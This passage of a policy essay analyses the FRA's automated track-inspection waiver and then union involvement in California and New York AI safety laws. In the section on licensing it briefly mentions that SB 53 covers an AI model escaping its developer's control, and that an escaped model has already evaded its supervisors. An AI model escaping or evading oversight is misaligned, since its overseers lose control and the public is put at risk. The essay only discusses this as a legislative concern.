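Acting on a defect can mean slowing trains down until a crew repairs it. The railroad must have a qualified person review the machine's data promptly, and the 24 hours begin only after that review. The new limit is much looser than the one proposed a year earlier, which would have given the railroad one hour from when the machine passed over the defect.

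The waiver lasts five years and is open to every railroad, including commuter lines. Railroads must train their inspectors in the new procedures, send the FRA monthly reports, and notify the agency of any derailment within 24 hours, however minor the damage. The FRA promised to publish the monthly reports with its own analysis, and it can suspend a railroad's waiver over safety concerns even if the railroad has met every condition.

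The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) described "only minor changes", such as collecting more data, to inspections done by people. That is misleading, because railroads can now halve the number of these inspections.

### Which objections changed the result

The FRA received 34 public comments. Railroads, business groups and free-market organisations mostly supported the request. Unions opposed it, as did a passengers' association, an association of state rail safety managers and members of Congress, including Larsen and Titus (2025). The non-union opponents had no inspection jobs to protect, although the politicians among them may want votes from people who do.

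The two most common objections were to the cut in visual inspections and to the time allowed for dealing with defects. The FRA changed both parts of the request and gave reasons for each:

- It wrote that keeping weekly visual inspections, along with its other conditions, would ease the public's most common concern. It also pointed out that one inspection a week was the most common frequency in the tests, and wanted more railroads to try it before allowing anything lower.
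- It cut the 72 hours to 24 because BNSF had met the shorter limit under its own waiver without any problems, and because nobody had given a good reason for a longer one.

Other changes seem to owe more to the FRA's own experience. The limits on defects came from BNSF's waiver. The FRA also rejected the railroads' plan to let a line fail for two months in a row, because too many geometry defects mean a higher risk of derailment. Several railroads had never reduced visual inspections in the tests, so every railroad must now report how much it has reduced them. If a railroad has not reduced them, the FRA will not accept its data as evidence that fewer inspections are safe.

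In his *Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision* (2025), Tony Cardwell, the union's president, wrote that the limits exist because "BMWED members forced those limits into place" with photographs, videos and reports of defects. This is partly true. The FRA took up the union's two main complaints, and the inspectors described faults in switches that the machines can't detect. But the FRA took its specific numbers from the tests and from BNSF, and it would have had those without the union.

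### How the defect limits work

The FRA sorts track into classes, each with its own maximum speed. A geometry defect is, roughly, a fault bad enough that the track no longer qualifies for its class. The defect counts as severe if the track drops two or more classes. For example, a fault that lowered the speed limit for freight trains from 60 miles per hour to 25 would be severe.

To keep using the waiver, a railroad must have no more than 2.0 defects and 0.1 severe defects per 100 miles that the machines test. Suppose a machine tests 250 miles and finds 6 defects, none of them severe:

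6 ÷ 250 × 100 = 2.4 defects per 100 miles

This rate is above 2.0, so the railroad must resume two visual inspections a week in the next inspection week and continue them until the rate is back within the limit. With 5 defects, the rate would be exactly 2.0, and the railroad could keep doing one inspection a week.

The limit is fairly demanding. Measuring cars run by the Federal Railroad Administration (2024) found 8,452 geometry faults in 188,146 miles in the first eleven months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles, which is over the limit. The comparison is rough because the FRA may choose worse track to survey. But the lines in the railroads' tests would also have failed before the tests began, at 3.08 per 100 miles, and passed easily afterwards, at 0.24.

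The limit on severe defects is harder to meet on a small group of lines. One severe defect in 250 miles is a rate of 0.4 per 100 miles, four times the maximum, and a railroad has to test at least 1,000 miles for one severe defect to be within the limit. This gives railroads a reason to combine their lines into large groups, which the waiver allows.

Averaging defects over a large group of track can hide a line in bad condition. CSX put all 4,516 miles of its waiver track into one group. The machines could find 90 defects in one run over that track without exceeding the limit of 2.0 per 100 miles. If all 90 were on the same 250 miles, that stretch would have 36 defects per 100 miles and still get only one visual inspection a week. The FRA could prevent this by also setting a limit for each line.

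The larger problem is that both limits count only geometry defects. If weekly inspections leave more rotten ties or loose fasteners in the track, neither count will rise unless the geometry changes too. BNSF's 2021 waiver included a measure of the defects that inspectors found, but the 2025 waiver has no automatic limit based on such defects. The monthly reports do list them, so the FRA could still notice a problem and suspend the waiver.

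### CSX and the first results

Union Pacific began using the waiver on 29 March 2026, and BNSF began using it on its southern lines a week later. CSX followed on 1 July, on about 3,000 route miles, including most of its busy East Coast corridor. The union estimates that the waiver would cover nearly a third of the largest railroads' track by July.

BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) summarises the figures that CSX gave the FRA for April, before it reduced any inspections:

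| | Miles | Geometry defects | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors | 56,989 | 0 | 252 |
| Machines | 26,730 | 60 | 60 |

Inspectors found none of the geometry defects, even though they covered twice as many miles. The machines reported 60, but inspectors could not confirm about a third of them when they checked. Some of those were probably false alarms. Others may have been real, because a machine measures the track under the weight of a train, and a hand tool may miss a rail that moves only when it is loaded. Even if all the unconfirmed defects were false alarms, the machines would still have found about 40 real ones. The 252 other defects support keeping inspectors as strongly as these 40 support using the machines.

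The union's summary of the first monthly reports emphasises the totals. On BNSF's southern lines, inspectors found 2,560 defects and machines found 157. On Union Pacific's lines, the figures were about 610 and 90. The machines were not testing for most of what the inspectors found, so these totals don't show that the machines work badly.

Data that BNSF submitted earlier are more useful to the union. Machines found 719 defects and inspectors found 156 geometry defects, but inspectors found at least 42 severe geometry defects and machines only 10. This suggests that inspectors still catch some of the worst geometry faults, perhaps because they check the track about eight times as often as a machine that runs monthly. But at Union Pacific, machines found 14 severe defects, while inspectors found only 16 geometry defects of any severity.

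The union also reports that inspectors found defects on track that a machine had recently inspected. The machine may have missed them, they may have appeared afterwards, or they may be of a kind it doesn't measure. The machine's measurements might show which, but the union says neither Union Pacific nor BNSF supplied them. CSX blacked out its track charts as confidential and declined to collect optional data on whether fewer inspections reduce injuries to inspectors, a benefit the industry had claimed in its petition.

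It is unclear what CSX's machines and inspectors have found since July. Norfolk Southern joined on 2 August. Four trains have derailed this year on its line just west of Altoona, Pennsylvania, two of them since then, according to the Altoona Mirror's *Norfolk Southern* (2026). But the company told the newspaper it had not reduced visual inspections in the region, so fewer inspections can't explain those two derailments.

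The FRA plans to decide after the first year whether to allow a further cut. It will have several months of data from each railroad, which is enough to compare defect rates but probably too little to detect a change in the rate of serious derailments, which are rare.

### The attempt to fix inspections by law

The union sought legislation without waiting for that review. In March 2026, members of both parties introduced the *Secure Tracks Act* in Congress, which would write into law two visual inspections a week for main lines in the faster track classes. *Senators Hawley and Baldwin Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from Senator Hawley's office, repeats the union's 26% figure in support of the bill.

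In May, Representative Dina Titus proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to a $580 billion transport bill. A House committee adopted it by 35 to 31, according to Roll Call's *Surface transportation bill approved by House committee* (2026). Five Republicans voted for it. Rick Larsen, the committee's senior Democrat, voted against it to honour an agreement with the chairman, although he had opposed the railroads' request in writing a year earlier. The committee also voted to require two crew members on freight trains, a railway version of the two-pilot rule, and then approved the whole bill by 62 to 2. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted on 27 May that the Senate committees had not yet released their own text. The amendment's progress since then is unclear.

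*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, 2026) would do much more than keep the second weekly inspection. It would forbid the government to waive a railroad safety rule if the alternative method "fails to identify or detect all defect conditions" that the FRA considers unsafe. No existing technology can detect all of these defects, so the amendment would end the current waiver's approach no matter how good its results were.

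Human inspectors would fail the same test. CSX's inspectors missed every geometry defect that its machines found in April. A fairer standard would be whether a mix of machines and people finds at least as many dangerous defects as two visual inspections a week do now, and finds them at least as early.

The amendment would also require fewer machine inspections than the waiver does, three or four a year on most busy main lines instead of twelve. Railroads could still choose to run the machines more often, as they do today. Congress could instead require both the monthly machine runs and the second visual inspection, which is closer to what the union says it wants. It could then let the FRA drop the second inspection on lines where the data show that it finds nothing the first one would miss.

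## Unions and professions in the debate over general AI safety laws

Track inspectors influenced a federal decision partly because they knew about faults that machines can't measure. Actors and care workers don't have similar knowledge of how an AI model might help someone make a biological weapon, but their unions have supported state laws on that danger since 2024. The unions mostly joined campaigns that AI safety groups had started. The AI bills that unions sponsored themselves were usually about jobs, pay or digital copies of performers.

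### Why a licence doesn't reach these dangers

California's SB 1047 and the later SB 53 concern frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose AI systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the incidents that SB 53 covers: a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

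Licensing laws cover services to patients and clients, so they could stop a chatbot from diagnosing a rash but not from helping someone attack a power grid. A thief who copied the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would ignore those laws.

A human-presence rule might help a little more, since a person who approves each action could catch some of a model's mistakes. But that person may be the attacker, and a model that has escaped control has already evaded its supervisors. Both bills therefore required developers to plan for these dangers and assess their models, and barred them from punishing employees who report a serious risk.

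The usual human baseline can't be used here either, because no profession does this work today. The nearest substitute is what people could do without the model, and both bills exclude harm caused by information that was already publicly available.

### Union support for SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over disasters.

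The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* lists 39 organisations that had registered their support by June 2024, only one of which, SEIU California, was a union. Most of the others were AI safety groups, investors and small technology companies. More unions joined over the summer. By the time Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, its supporters also included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the food workers' union UFCW, the Iron Workers and the California Federation of Labor Unions, according to the sponsors' press release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, 2024).

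SAG-AFTRA, which has about 160,000 members, wrote to Newsom after both houses had passed SB 1047. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024) reports that the union described the bill's tests for cyberattacks and bioweapons and said it "knows all too well the potential dangers that AI poses". Its members had experienced fake pornography and stolen likenesses, which are real harms but not ones the bill addressed. The letter showed Newsom that a well-known union cared about the bill, which may matter to a politician, but it gave him no new evidence about bioweapons.

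More than 125 actors, directors and other entertainment figures, including SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator, signed a second letter. They thanked Newsom for signing bills to protect artists and said SB 1047 was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI* (2024).

Self-interest explains this support less well than it explains the Teamsters' bills on driverless trucks. A studio could replace an actor with a model that had passed every test in SB 1047. The bill might have helped actors by slowing AI development somewhat, but a union that wanted to protect jobs could have found much more direct ways to do it.

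Employees of AI companies seem to be the ones who changed the bill's text. Staff at Google and OpenAI had published a letter saying that existing whistleblower law didn't cover their concerns, because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts. They had seen how the companies handled risk, and they asked for something specific. Soon afterwards the Assembly committee recommended wider protection, and the bill's sponsors added it, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). The letter may not have been the only cause, since news reports about OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements came out around the same time.

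### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The California Federation of Labor Unions, SEIU California and a regional council of the Iron Workers registered support, along with more than 50 other organisations. SAG-AFTRA was not among them. Encode (2025), one of the sponsors, also sent Newsom a letter from 23 groups, none of them unions, which based their case mainly on the harm social media had done to children.

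One provision of the bill benefited unions directly. It set up a 14-member group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research, and reserved three seats for unions whose members AI affects. The seats give those unions no power over how companies test their models.

Legislators weakened the bill before the final votes, despite the unions' support. They removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so an outside tester who finds a dangerous flaw has less protection than an employee. According to the committee's analysis, these changes were meant to address opponents' concerns. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

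New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stricter than California's law when it passed the legislature that June. It required developers to report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. In a letter published by Tech Oversight (2025), parents said that some of the largest AI companies were lobbying hard against it. Governor Hochul signed an amended version in December.

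It is unclear whether any major union took a formal position on the RAISE Act, but an arts organisation did. Dance/NYC's *Urge Govenor Hochul to Sign the RAISE Act for AI Protections* (2025) asked members to support the act as a step towards "AI protections for cultural and other workers". Nothing in the act protects dancers' jobs, so the organisation presumably hoped that one AI law would make the next easier to pass.

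### What unions sponsored themselves

The difference between joining a campaign and leading one is clearer when the bills are side by side:

| Bill | Subject | Unions' part | Latest known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (2024) | Disasters caused by frontier models | Supported | Vetoed |
| California AB 2602 and AB 1836 (2024) | Digital copies of living and dead performers | SAG-AFTRA campaigned for them | Law |
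| California SB 53 (2025) | Disasters caused by frontier models | Supported | Law |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Disasters caused by frontier models | Unclear | Law |
| New York S8391 and S8420-A (2025) | Copies of dead performers, and artificial performers in advertisements | SAG-AFTRA campaigned for them | Law |
| New York FAIR News Act (2026) | Disclosure of AI-written news | Broad union coalition led the campaign | Passed both houses |
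| California SB 947 (2026) | Software that disciplines or fires workers | California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored it | Passed the Senate |

SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator called AB 2602 "one of our top legislative priorities", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). SAG-AFTRA reported that Newsom signed the bill at the union's headquarters. Less than two weeks later, he vetoed SB 1047. In 2025 SAG-AFTRA also sponsored a bill to make AI developers tell copyright owners how their work had been used.

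The Writers Guild of America East's *NY FAIR News Act Combined Support Memos* (2026) contains statements supporting the news bill from film, press and general unions and from the unionised staff of many newsrooms. The legislature passed the bill in June 2026, according to NABET-CWA's *AI Legislative Victory Close for CWA Political Activists*.

According to the California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), SB 947 would forbid employers to rely solely on software when they discipline or fire someone. This is a kind of human-presence rule, though it protects the worker being evaluated rather than the manager whose job the software might do. Union leaders were talking about replacement and surveillance at work, not bioweapons, when they told Newsom that failing to protect workers from AI could hurt his chances of becoming president, according to the California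 State Senate's *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers to rein in artificial*.

Unions can get some of what they want without a law. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*, reports that SAG-AFTRA's head considers contract bargaining the fastest and most effective way to regulate AI. That may be true for artificial actors, but a contract with a film studio can't require an AI developer to test whether its model could help with cyberattacks.

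### The fight over federal preemption

Preemption means that a federal law overrides state laws. If Congress broadly preempted state AI laws, it could remove both SB 53 and a state's rules on digital copies of actors, so supporters of either have a reason to oppose broad preemption.

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to put a ten-year ban on most state AI regulation into a budget bill. The AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the ban, and in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Unions were only one part of the opposition, which also included state attorneys general, Republican governors and child safety groups. But musicians' interests probably did matter. Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed the amendment to remove the ban, represents Tennessee, which has a large music industry and a law protecting performers' voices. She warned that the ban would let technology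 companies exploit creators, children and conservatives.

In March 2026, the White House again asked Congress to preempt state AI laws. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) reports that Blackburn still had doubts about overriding the states so broadly. Scientific publishers and trademark owners were also lobbying to protect copyrights and brands. How much unions did about the 2026 plan is less clear.

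Unions also want federal rules on AI in the workplace. The AFL-CIO, the American Federation of Teachers and other unions asked Congress for strong "guardrails" to help working people, in a letter published by the Economic Policy Institute. Encode, an AI safety group, also signed the letter, supporting the unions on workplace rules much as unions had supported it on SB 1047 and SB 53.

### Ball's warning about a central regulator

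Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sees threatened occupations as a reason not to create a central AI regulator. AI could do much of the work of teachers, doctors, lawyers, bankers and journalists, who belong to some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. If one agency had authority over all advanced AI, each of these groups could ask it for protection, and the agency would become a "legal chokepoint". Ball's example of such protection is a rule requiring a licensed professional to review any AI output that competes with the profession's work.

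This goes further than the usual theory of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies are the main danger. Ball accepts that occupations have every right to lobby. But he thinks it is a political choice whether the public's gain is worth a profession's loss, and that elected legislators should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to a supposedly technical agency. He would have the government authorise competing private bodies to certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and developers who obtained it would be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

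Ball is right that occupations will ask for such rules, as the Illinois social workers did. But the social workers asked a legislature, and Ball wants legislatures to settle these disputes. Legislatures have often given incumbents what they wanted. South Carolina's legislature banned online lens prescriptions outright, while the FDA, a technical agency, asked the same company for evidence. But an agency with power over every use of AI would have a much broader remit than the FDA and would attract many more lobbyists.

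The June 2024 version of SB 1047 would have created the Frontier Model Division, the nearest thing to Ball's regulator. No association of doctors, lawyers or teachers appears among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. Such associations had little to gain from the division, because it would have set technical thresholds and accredited auditors but could not have decided who may give medical advice.

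The established industries on the list mostly opposed the bill. They included manufacturers, fuel retailers and the California Land Title Association, whose members check who owns property. These businesses may expect to buy AI more than to be harmed by it. Ball's list of threatened groups includes the whole healthcare industry, but a hospital may welcome software that does a doctor's work, just as hospitals paid to loosen the rules on nurse practitioners.

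This suggests that the danger Ball describes depends on how much an agency may regulate. An optometrist has nothing to ask of a body that deals only with incidents harming more than 50 people or costing $1 billion. If legislators also gave that body authority over bad advice and lost jobs, Ball's prediction would probably come true.

### Workers as a counterweight to AI companies

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, want workers to lobby more. They worry about regulatory capture by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which know more about their models than any official and have money to spend on influence. They argue that workers should have an equal voice so that company lobbying doesn't prevail over workers' rights. They also want developers to disclose their training data and pay the people whose work they used.

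One objection to including AI's effects on work in AI safety is that safety efforts should concentrate on catastrophes, because the stakes are highest there. One reply is that catastrophes can build up gradually. If AI makes many people poorer and concentrates power in a few companies, society may become too unstable to cope with other dangers. Another is that people are bad at judging distant risks, so it would be unwise to rely entirely on those judgements. Both replies support considering AI's effects on work, but neither shows that a rule protecting jobs would prevent a cyberattack.

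The record partly supports their proposal. Unions and famous actors asked Newsom to sign SB 1047, but OpenAI, Google and Meta asked him not to, and he vetoed it. Labour backed SB 53, which became law, but so did Anthropic, and the late changes to the bill were ones its opponents wanted. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and many of its competitors already did. The law would therefore cost Anthropic little, but could raise costs for rivals that did less.

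Workers were a better counterweight on whistleblower protection, but they were AI companies' own employees. Unlike actors or ironworkers, they could tell legislators what happened inside the companies.

Hazra and colleagues accept that "other special interest groups" can also capture regulators. Unions are such groups, but the paper treats only the companies as likely to capture them.

### Competition for time and votes

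Legislators who spend time on protecting actors' likenesses have less time for risks such as bioweapons. The best evidence of this competition for time comes from Congress. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist whose firm represents Waymo, told Bloomberg Government that "limited floor time" and the number of groups involved, "from tech and energy to creators", made agreement on the White House plan difficult. But that plan would have overridden state laws, so the crowded debate may have protected SB 53.

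Lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI work in the last quarter of 2025, 38% more than a year earlier. That total covers every AI issue, so it doesn't show whether lobbying on copyright and jobs is displacing lobbying on severe risks.

In California in 2024, there was little sign that likeness laws crowded out support for general AI safety laws. NAVA (2024), a voice actors' association, published a letter asking Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on disclosing training data. The legislature passed both, along with the two likeness bills, and Newsom signed all but SB 1047. He may have thought the likeness laws did enough for Hollywood, but none of his known statements suggest this.

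The votes don't show that unions saved SB 1047 either. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1 in May, according to the state's chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill (CalChamber, 2024). More unions had backed it by the final Senate vote in August, but the margin narrowed to 30 to 9. AI companies were also lobbying harder by then, so the unions may have prevented a larger loss of support. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16, seven votes more than a majority of its 80 members, so unions would have had to win over at least eight of those 48 to decide the result. SAG-AFTRA's letter arrived after the Assembly had voted, so it can't have influenced any of them.

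None of these records shows a legislator voting for a safety bill because a union asked, or a committee dropping one to make room for a bill about jobs. A count of AI bills by subject would help but would not show which bills competed for the same hearing. Researchers could find better evidence by comparing committee hours before and after unions brought in their own AI bills, and by checking whether legislators who usually vote with unions changed their position on SB 1047 once unions endorsed it.
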